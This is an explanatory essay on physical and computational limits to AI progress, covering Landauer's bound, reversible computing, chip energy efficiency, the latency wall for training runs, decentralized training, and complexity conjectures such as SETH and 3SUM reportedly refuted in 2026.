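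Fredkin gates can do everything that ordinary gates do. If the inputs are a, b and 0, the third output is a AND b. The other two outputs are leftovers, which contain what one would need to recover a and b. A long computation produces a great many of these leftovers, and erasing them would cost all the energy that the gates had saved. Bennett's procedure gets rid of them in another way:

1. Run the computation forwards and keep every leftover bit.
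2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. Run the computation backwards, so that each gate undoes its own step and the machine returns to its starting state.

This leaves only the input and a copy of the answer. If the answer is 1,000 bits long and somebody later erases it, the minimum energy under Landauer's bound is at most that of erasing 1,000 bits, even if the computation took 10^15 steps.

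The machine must also avoid ordinary friction. Bennett and Landauer imagine balls moving through pipes full of an ideal fluid, whose drag is proportional to their speed. Moving the balls more slowly reduces the energy lost per step, with no lower limit. Their real-life example is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes. It moves back and forth along the DNA almost at random, with a slight chemical push forward. The weaker the push, the less energy the enzyme uses per letter.

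Bennett and Landauer's article concludes that "there seems to be no minimum" to the energy lost in a logic step. Markov writes that quantum mechanics prohibits zero-energy computation, because faster computation requires more energy. This leads to a limit on speed but doesn't contradict their conclusion, because a machine can need energy to run fast without losing it as heat, just as a pendulum needs energy to swing.

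Landauer's bound is therefore fundamental as a limit on erasing bits and conditional as a limit on computing.

### Why reversible computers are rare

Reversible machines save energy by running slowly, so doing the same work takes more chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compare the hardware and electricity costs of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. It sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity cost about $3,000. Suppose a reversible version cost the same and used a tenth of the energy per operation at a tenth of the speed. Ten of them would do the work of one H100, saving $2,700 of electricity but adding $270,000 to the price of the hardware.

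Keeping leftover bits instead of erasing them also takes memory. At 10^15 operations a second, even one leftover bit per operation would fill 125 terabytes every second. The machine can free the memory by frequently running backwards, but then it has to repeat more of its work.

Errors also make it hard to compute without giving off heat. Bennett and Landauer describe a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, in which heat alone would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. Correcting a ball's path means discarding the information about how it strayed, which gives off heat. Bennett and Landauer also describe a clockwork design that tolerates jostling, but it needs perfectly rigid parts with no static friction.

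Reversible logic would also save less energy in a conventional chip than one might expect. Markov notes that 30 to 60% of the energy goes into wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them, where the logic is already reversible. He also mentions superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin using less energy than Landauer's bound but apparently could not be scaled up.

### How far a real chip is from the bound

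The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules. Comparing this with Landauer's bound requires assuming how many bits each operation erases.

| Bits erased per operation | Landauer cost at 300 K | Actual energy is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 16: two 16-bit numbers become one | 4.6 × 10^-20 J | 15 million |
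| 480: one per transistor switched, low estimate | 1.4 × 10^-18 J | 500,000 |
| 48,000: one per transistor switched, high estimate | 1.4 × 10^-16 J | 5,000 |

The last two rows use the range Ho and colleagues give for an efficient chip working on 4-bit numbers, 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. They assume that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the numbers' length, so a 16-bit multiplier is 16 times larger than a 4-bit one. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but a severalfold improvement would not change the conclusion.

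Ordinary transistors will reach practical energy limits well before Landauer's bound. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs an energy barrier 10 to 100 times higher than the minimum, and ordinary circuits turn nearly all of that energy into heat each time they switch. Charging the wires also takes energy, which depends on their length, the voltage and the capacitance (how much charge a wire holds per volt). The capacitance per centimetre had hardly changed in 15 years.

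Ho and colleagues assigned a plausible range to each of these quantities and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The uncertainty is a factor of about five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s.

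Current chips are much closer to this limit than to Landauer's, but it is also much less secure because it depends on design choices. Ho and colleagues restrict it to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from processing, use no engineered nanomaterials and discard the energy used in each switch.

The limit is also only loosely related to what an AI system can do, because it applies to operations per joule. By the same square rule, a 4-bit operation needs about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. If developers can train a model with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and get the same quality, they get about 16 times as many operations per joule without improving the transistors. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of operations needed.

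### Is the brain already at the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows in energy, speed and memory traffic together. He accepts that it uses far more than kT ln 2 per signal, but thinks this is the wrong comparison. In his view, a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, multiplies and adds continuous quantities, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. Sending signals along the brain's wiring uses most of the energy. He was arguing partly against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said that the brain's energy use was about a million times the thermodynamic limit.

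If Cannell is right, a machine that matched the brain would have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware. It could not then become vastly more capable just by designing better chips for itself, so he expects a slower takeoff. Gietelink Oldenziel, who ran a contest to have these claims checked, calls them radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the physics. One disagreement is over how much energy it takes to erase a bit reliably. Cannell holds that it takes about 50 times the minimum, and his critic doubts this.

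The bead experiment partly supports the critic. Its barrier was more than 8 kT high while the bit was stored, yet the heat given off approached 0.7 kT, so a high barrier doesn't have to mean a large energy loss. But those erasures took many seconds and failed a few per cent of the time. Nerve cells signal in milliseconds, and Cannell could still be right about devices that have to work that fast.

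Another objection was that synapses move thousands of molecules and ions to pass on a signal, and nobody had shown why they need so many.

Even if the brain is optimal, AI could still surpass it. A gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, so it could do the work of that many if its chips matched the brain's efficiency, and it would not be limited to the size of a skull. Cannell has used his argument to support an early arrival of human-level AI, since an efficient brain cannot be doing much more computation than current chips can. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that hardware would be the deciding factor, and thought that finding algorithms as capable as the brain's came first.

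### Dettmers and Fu on today's chips

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making AI models cheaper to run, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do most of what people can do. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss AGI and superintelligence as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical".

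Bennett and Landauer opened their article with the same observation and concluded from it that there was no minimum energy. Dettmers's conclusion requires a more specific premise. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he argues that GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, will not improve meaningfully because of the resources needed to move data between memory and processor.

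Fetching a 16-bit number from a chip's main memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Unless the chip uses each number it fetches in hundreds of operations, it spends most of its energy on moving data.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. He adds that the models available at the time had been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest chips.

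Both men are partly describing the same fact, since idle arithmetic units are often waiting for data. Fu expects better software and chip design to shorten the wait. There is room for improvement, but it is limited, because going from 20% to full use would give a fivefold gain that could not be repeated.

Dettmers may well be right that GPUs are running out of easy improvements. That would slow one source of progress, but it would rule out AGI only if AGI needed much more computation than people could get from extra chips, better software and different designs. His argument, as summarised there, does not show that AGI needs that much. The bottleneck comes from separating memory from processing, which is again one of the design choices that Ho and colleagues list.

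Dettmers still thinks AI is useful. In *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), he writes that with AI agents, research work that used to take a year now takes weeks, sometimes days.

### Electricity as a matter of building and money

Data centres can also run short of electricity, because supplying it takes power stations, grid connections, permits and investors. This supply limit has little to do with thermodynamics.

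In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's AI chips to more than a million, drawing over a gigawatt, according to the *‘AI hardware’ directory*. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues use, a gigawatt costs about $0.9 billion a year. A million chips at the H100's 2023 price would cost $30 billion. AI companies could therefore pay several times the going rate for electricity before it became their main expense, but they have trouble getting a quick connection to the grid.

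The most recent American forecast, SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), reported on 1 November that the data centres planned for 2027 were "largely locked in". Those planned for 2028 were less certain, and the biggest single risk to them was a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

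Supply limits of this kind can still be severe. To get 200 times as much computation from a one-gigawatt site by adding power alone, a company would need 200 gigawatts, around 40% of average US electricity use. Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests that better conventional chips could eventually do the same work with the original gigawatt, but probably not for another two decades.

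## The speed of light and the size of training runs

A company with enough electricity and chips still has to move signals between the chips, and no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A processor running at 5 gigahertz takes a step every fifth of a nanosecond, and light travels 6 centimetres in that time. Markov points out that this distance is close to the size of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower than light and cannot cross the chip in one step.

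The speed of light also limits how much splitting a job among many processors can speed it up. Markov takes the argument from a 1988 article by Fisher. In t time steps, signals can reach the output only from processors within a distance proportional to t. The volume of that region grows as t cubed, and each processor in it can do at most t steps of work, so the total work is at most about t to the fourth power. A job requiring 10^28 steps of work therefore takes at least about 10^7 time steps, however many processors share it. At a nanosecond per time step, that is a hundredth of a second, which is no obstacle to training an AI model.

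### How fast a kilogram can compute

Quantum mechanics sets another speed limit, which depends on energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), asked how quickly a physical system can change into a state that is perfectly distinguishable from its present one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. If the system's average energy is E, measured from the lowest energy it could have, the change takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, gives a short proof:

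1. Write the system's state as a mixture of states with definite energies Eₙ and weights pₙ that add up to 1. Each component turns like a clock hand, at a rate proportional to its energy.
2. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one has two parts: the average of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and minus the average of sin(Eₙt/ħ), where ħ is h/2π. The states are perfectly distinguishable only when both parts are zero.
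3. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Put Eₙt/ħ in place of x and take the average. The average cosine is then at least 1 − 4Et/h, minus 2/π times the average sine.
4. Setting both averages to zero leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

A system can therefore make at most 4E/h, or 2E/(πħ), such changes per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of about 5.4 × 10^50 changes per second. Dividing the energy among more processors leaves the total the same, because each then runs more slowly.

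Lloyd's laptop would have to convert its whole mass into energy usable for logic. Its memory would be at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He also assumes complete control over the laptop's state. By Landauer's bound, correcting errors gives off heat, and even with one error in ten billion steps the laptop would have to shed 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with a bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate falls to about 10^40 steps per second.

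An H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A data centre with a million of these chips could do about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. Even if each operation counts as 10,000 elementary steps, that is about 2 × 10^25 steps per second. The limit for the one-kilogram laptop is still about 3 × 10^25 times higher, although the data centre weighs thousands of tonnes.

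Lloyd's calculation also assumes something that Margolus and Levitin did not prove. Their theorem limits how fast a system can change to a perfectly distinguishable state, and Lloyd counted each logical step as one such change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer for which this assumption is wrong. Its clock is a broad wave spread over many steps of the program. As the wave moves, each state overlaps heavily with the one before, so a program of any length passes through only about three perfectly distinguishable states.

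Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed, but he argues that a limit can't be derived from energy alone. It needs further premises, such as a maximum signal speed together with a maximum density of parts. The quantum bound is a fundamental limit on how fast a system reaches distinguishable states, but deriving a limit on computing from it requires more physics.

### Steps that have to wait their turn

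The claim that delay will cap AI training involves much longer times, measured in millionths of a second. It starts from the fact that some of the work in training must be done in order.

A language model consists of layers, each of which multiplies large tables of numbers (matrices) and passes the result to the next. In pretraining, the computer runs a batch of text forwards through the layers and measures the loss, then works backwards through them to calculate how each of the model's settings, or parameters, should change. It updates the parameters before starting the next batch. Thousands of chips can share the work on one batch, but each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start, and each batch needs the previous update to be complete. The minimum duration of a run is therefore the number of updates, times the number of multiplications that must happen in sequence in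 each update, times the shortest possible delay for each multiplication.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, quantify this. They assumed a model with 100 layers, each requiring two matrix multiplications forwards and two backwards, so each update takes 400 multiplications in sequence. They allowed at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication, because an Nvidia A100 chip took about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest one in their tests, and the chips also need time to exchange results. An update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a three-month run can fit at most about 2.2 billion updates.

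At 4 million tokens per batch, those updates cover 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. A common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model that fits has about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP in all. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the latency wall, where latency means delay. Adding chips does not help beyond this limit, because the extra chips would sit idle.

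Utilization, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use, drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because of the amount of data the chips have to move. Using more chips means cutting the multiplications into smaller pieces. Halving the width of a square multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to be moved only to a quarter. An H100 needs pieces roughly 900 numbers wide to stay busy, and with smaller ones it spends part of its time waiting for memory. A company willing to pay for chips that sit idle part of the time can go further, since each extra chip still adds some speed until the run reaches the latency wall.

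### What the wall is made of

| Premise | Baseline | What Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Three months | Keep it |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens, or slow growth with the size of the run | Relax it: faster growth keeps training efficient up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Model shape | 100 layers, or more for larger models | Relax it: wider, shallower models would raise both limits |
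| Chips and network | H100 servers on standard links | Relax it: a tenth of the delay and fast links everywhere keep training efficient up to 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Amount of text | 20 tokens per parameter | Keep it |
| Training method | Each update waits for the one before | Keep it |

The wall rises with the square of the batch size and of the run's length, and falls with the square of the number of layers and of the delay. Extending a run from three months to nine would therefore raise it ninefold. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same work, explains that companies rarely train for more than six months because the hardware and methods go out of date.

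Better hardware helps much more when several parts improve together. In the simulations, cutting every delay to a tenth raised the size of training run at which efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to only 10^29 FLOP. Faster links alone raised it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the two changes together raised it more than a thousandfold.

Batch size matters most. Each update relies on an average over the batch, and a larger batch makes the average more accurate. Past a certain size, the average is accurate enough that adding more text helps little. In a model that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, a batch of this critical size achieves half the improvement that an infinitely large batch would.

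The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. Nobody knows quite how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume as a baseline that a run with a million times more computation can use batches ten times larger. DeepSeek's measurements suggest the batches could be nearly a hundred times larger. At that growth rate, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic, the wall could move to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Epoch AI also tried a less extreme estimate from another 2024 paper, which moved the fall in efficiency to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

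The speed of light accounts for only a small part of the 9 microseconds, since light crosses a hall 100 metres wide in a third of a microsecond. If this travel time were the only delay, and every other premise stayed the same, the wall would be about 700 times higher, at around 1.7 × 10^34 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think 0.9 microseconds is about the best that anything like present-day connections could achieve.

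The speed of light is a law of nature, but in this derivation it only sets a minimum for one of the numbers. People choose the batch size, the number of layers, the length of the run and even the width of the data center hall, so the limit on the size of training runs is conditional.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reaches similar totals from quite different premises. It assumes a nine-month run and batches of 60 million tokens, and puts the largest possible run between 7 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the longer run and larger batches raise the limit, but the paper also assumes slower communication and deeper models, which lower it.

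### The largest runs so far

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run known by July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is a fortieth of the point where efficiency falls and about a 40,000th of the latency wall. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's premises, a run of that size would need about 10 million updates, and the delays would total only about 10 hours.

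Companies often keep the size of their runs secret, so larger ones may exist. The size of data centres gives a rough check on how large they could be. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) gave that figure per month and expected a site called Colossus 2 to more than double it by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 in November 2026 as the largest AI data centre in the world. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 such runs a month, Colossus 2 would provide about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, roughly an eighth of the amount at which efficiency starts to fall.

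The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and the latency wall in early 2032. The first date is close enough to matter to people designing data centres now.

The second date is much less plausible, because money and power would probably run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A run at the wall would cost more than 20 trillion dollars. It would need nearly 3 billion H100s even at full speed, and they would draw about 2,000 gigawatts, roughly four times average US electricity use. Better chips would reduce the cost, the number of chips and the power needed, but Epoch AI also found that power and chip supply would limit training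 well before latency did.

Even then, the wall would limit only how much computation one model's pretraining could use in a fixed period, and better algorithms could still produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

### Training across distant sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a company can spread one training run over several data centres, but this makes the delays much longer. Light in a glass fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, over 500 times the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for a multiplication.

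How much this matters depends on what the sites send each other. If they split every layer between them, each of the 400 multiplications in an update would have to wait for a signal from the other site. An update would take at least 2 seconds, and 10 million updates would take nearly eight months. But each site can keep a full copy of the model, work on its own share of the batch and exchange results once per update. If an exchange takes 10 milliseconds there and back, the distance adds only about 28 hours to the run.

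Companies already train single models at more than one site. Google DeepMind used several data centres for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, though it is not clear how far apart they were. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed.

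Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) examined a much larger run, of 10 gigawatts, spread over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. It concluded that such a run is feasible, although developers will probably build multi-gigawatt data centres first. The sites would need extremely fast links, which AIgazine puts at several petabits (million billion bits) per second. Spreading out a run solves the power supply problem but doesn't raise the latency wall, because each update still can't start until the one before it has finished.

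Volunteers with home computers face a harder version of the problem. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. At that speed, sending one 16-bit number for each parameter of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model would take about 25 hours, and the simplest method requires this for every update. These projects therefore need methods that exchange far less data. Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible even at the scale of the leading models, and finds that it has been growing about twentyfold a year. But it thinks these projects are unlikely to match the leading companies' chip counts before the end of the decade.

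## Running-time limits that rest on unproven conjectures

Energy and the speed of light limit how fast a machine can carry out its steps, but the number of steps a task needs is a mathematical question. A proof that a task needs at least a certain number of steps is called a *lower bound*, and strong lower bounds for ordinary computers are extremely hard to find. Researchers therefore usually assume that one well-studied problem is hard and deduce that others are too. In October 2026, AI systems refuted four of the best-known assumptions, one of which had supported a limit on how quickly language models can process long texts.

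### P, NP and 3-SAT

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow introduces the subject with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, because there are far too many sets of 300 users to try them all and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

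P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proven it.

The standard example of a problem in NP is *3-SAT*. It has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists positions for up to three switches, such as "switch 1 on, switch 2 off or switch 3 on", and is obeyed if at least one of those switches is in its listed position. The task is to determine whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are 2^100 settings, or about 10^30.

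In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed how to translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT puzzle without making it much larger. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that are equivalent in this sense, including the search for a group of friends.

Some arguments about AI use P ≠ NP or a closely related conjecture as a premise, including van Rooij and colleagues' proof that human-like AI is unlearnable. Few proven results could replace these premises. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that researchers have not proved that any problem in NP requires general circuits, which can imitate any ordinary computer, to grow faster than in proportion to the input.

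### How a reduction carries hardness across

A *reduction* translates one problem into another. If problem A translates quickly into problem B, a fast method for B also solves A quickly. So if A has no fast method, neither does B. Researchers use this to derive lower bounds on running time.

A reduction that Ryan Williams published in 2005 goes from switch puzzles to a problem called *orthogonal vectors*. The input is two lists of n vectors, where a vector is a row of 0s and 1s. The task is to find one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in both. Comparing every pair takes about n squared comparisons. The translation has three steps:

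1. Divide the N switches into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) settings of each half.
2. Turn each half-setting into a vector with one digit per rule. The digit is 0 if this half already obeys the rule on its own, and 1 if it does not.
3. Search for an orthogonal pair. If no position has a 1 in both vectors, then at least one half obeys each rule, so the two halves together solve the puzzle.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example with switches x1 and x2 in one half and y1 and y2 in the other. The rules are "x1 on or y1 on", "x1 off or y2 on" and "x2 on or y1 off". Each half's setting gives a vector with a 1 for every rule it doesn't satisfy. Setting x1 off and x2 on satisfies only the last two rules, which gives 100. Setting y1 on and y2 off satisfies only the first, which gives 011. These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two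 settings together satisfy all three rules. If y1 and y2 are both off, the vector is 110, which shares a 1 with 100 in the first position because neither half satisfies the first rule.

For 100 switches, each list has 2^50 vectors, so comparing all pairs takes 2^100 comparisons, the same as trying every setting. A method that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would solve the puzzle in (2^50)^1.9 = 2^95 steps, or 2^(0.95N) for N switches. So if no method solves the puzzle that fast, no method solves orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps.

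The reduction turns a puzzle into vectors but not the reverse, so a fast method for puzzles would not necessarily help with vectors that came from somewhere else.

### Four conjectures and the reasons for believing them

P ≠ NP is too weak an assumption to give precise limits on running time. It would rule out polynomial-time methods for 3-SAT but allow a method that took 2^(√n) steps. To derive precise limits, researchers made more specific assumptions.

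The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) concerns SAT problems with longer clauses. Under SETH, algorithms may be somewhat faster than 2^n for any given clause length, but their advantage shrinks towards nothing as the clauses get longer, so no single improvement, such as 2^(0.95n), works for every length.

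The other two conjectures are about problems that computers solve every day. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n^2 steps, and the conjecture was that no method takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network with n points. Textbook methods take about n^3 steps, and the conjecture was that no method takes n^(3−ε) steps.

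About two years before the refutations, William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, drafted an account of why people believed all this. He posted it on 1 November 2026 because it was out of date. He gave three reasons for believing P ≠ NP. First, many people had tried and failed to solve 3-SAT quickly, which he thought worth noting but did not count as mathematical evidence. Second, a fast method for 3-SAT would put every problem in NP into P, which he found more compelling. The third reason was his own opinion.

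For ETH, 3SUM and shortest paths, he could cite only failed attempts to find faster methods and his own opinion. Nobody had a theorem like Cook and Levin's for these conjectures, and he doubted that one was possible. About 15 to 20 problems were known to be linked to 3SUM, and a similar number to shortest paths, so that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for its whole group. That is some evidence, but much less than the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems from all over science provide.

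Gasarch still called the conjectures widely believed, although they rested largely on failed attempts of the kind that Hossenfelder warned against treating as proof of a limit.

### From SETH to a limit on attention

*Attention* is the step in which a language model compares every token with every other. For each token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies i's query by token j's key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score s(i,j). The weight of token j is e^s(i,j) divided by the sum of e^s(i,k) over all tokens k. The result for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

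A text of n tokens needs n squared scores, which is a million for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. A model repeats this calculation many times across its layers. Developers would therefore like a method whose running time grows more slowly, even if its results are approximate.

Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that whether attention can be approximated in far fewer than n² steps depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys can be. If the numbers stay well below √(log n), and each query and key contains about log n of them, a method exists that takes barely more than n steps and makes negligible errors. If the numbers can reach the order of √(log n), then under SETH no method that takes n^(2−q) steps, for any fixed q above zero, can guarantee errors below n^(−C) for a certain constant C. But C might be very large, so the theorem left open whether a fast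 method could achieve an error of n^(−100), which is too small for anyone to notice.

In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues closed this gap in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They assumed values between 0 and 1, so a program that ignores the text and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They proved that under SETH, no method taking n^(2−q) steps can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs.

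Their proof starts from a result of Rubinstein (2018), in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, about two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s. Under SETH, finding a pair of strings that is even approximately the closest takes nearly n squared steps. The proof then turns this search into an attention calculation:

1. Turn the strings in one list into queries and those in the other into keys, so that closer strings get higher scores.
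2. Choose a distance t and add dummy keys. Set their score so that a string closer than t beats the dummies and a string farther away loses to them.
3. Scale up the scores. Because the weights are exponential, a single close key then outweighs all the dummies, while all the distant keys together count for almost nothing.
4. Give the real keys the value 1 and the dummies the value 0. The result for a query is now close to 1 if some string lies within distance t, and close to 0 otherwise.
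5. Repeat this for each distance that matters. There are only about log n of them, because the strings are that short.

An approximation with an error below 0.5 can tell a result near 1 from a result near 0. A fast approximate method for attention would therefore find close pairs quickly. By Rubinstein's result, that would contradict SETH.

Haverbeck and colleagues extended the argument to two shortcuts that developers use. The first is to organise the earlier text in advance so that each new token takes less computation. Under SETH, no polynomial amount of preparation, however large, can guarantee a useful approximation in much less than n steps per token. The second is to look only at the few tokens that receive most of the attention. Under SETH, no method can reliably find those tokens in much less than n steps, even if one token receives nearly all the attention.

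The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every input, including inputs constructed to hide a close pair among the tokens. Haverbeck and colleagues state that it does not rule out fast methods that work well on typical text, and many such methods exist. They conclude that a fast method has to exploit some regularity in its inputs. Developers could also build a model without attention. Even before October 2026, the limit therefore depended on both an unproven conjecture and a particular design.

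### October 2026

On 5 October Josh Alman, who co-wrote the 2023 attention result, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted methods that solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude had found the central algorithm and checked the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains that researchers had already reduced both problems to a third, which amounts to calculating a small selection of the entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. They did this to show that the third problem was hard, and many had come to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

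Claude's algorithm uses Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers but leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The old reductions then turned this improvement into faster methods for many problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods, without success.

OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own algorithm soon afterwards. For rules of any fixed length, OpenAI's method takes at most about 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps to count the settings that obey every rule, where C is a constant that the company did not calculate. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

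*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. A puzzle's solutions are easy to count if its switches fall into groups that share no rules, because one can count the solutions for each group and multiply. Hard puzzles do not separate like this. The method adds a parameter, T, that gradually changes which switches each rule depends on. At T = 0 the puzzle is the original one, and at certain other values it nearly separates into small groups. The calculated total is a polynomial in T, so the method can compute it at values where doing so takes little computation and extrapolate back to T = 0.

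The example has three switches and the rules "1 on or 2 on" and "2 on or 3 on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of (1−T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. At T = 1 this rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle separates into a group with three solutions and a group with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with slope −2, so at T = 0 it must be 5. Most of the difficulty in the full method lies in finding the slopes with little computation, because the puzzle separates only at exactly T = 1.

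### How much faster the new methods are

| Conjecture | Claimed minimum number of steps | New method | Work saved at n = 1 billion, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | About n^2 | n^1.9992 | 1.6% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | About n^3 | n^2.9995 | 1.0% |
| ETH | 2^(cn) for some fixed c | 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) | Depends on C |
| SETH | Close to 2^n for long rules | The same form, with a C for each rule length | Depends on C |

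The figure for 3SUM comes from dividing n^2 by n^1.9992, which leaves n^0.0008. For a billion numbers this is 1.017, so the new method needs 1.6% fewer steps. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new method halved the number of steps. In practice even the 1.6% saving would disappear, because the new method has far more overhead per step than the textbook one.

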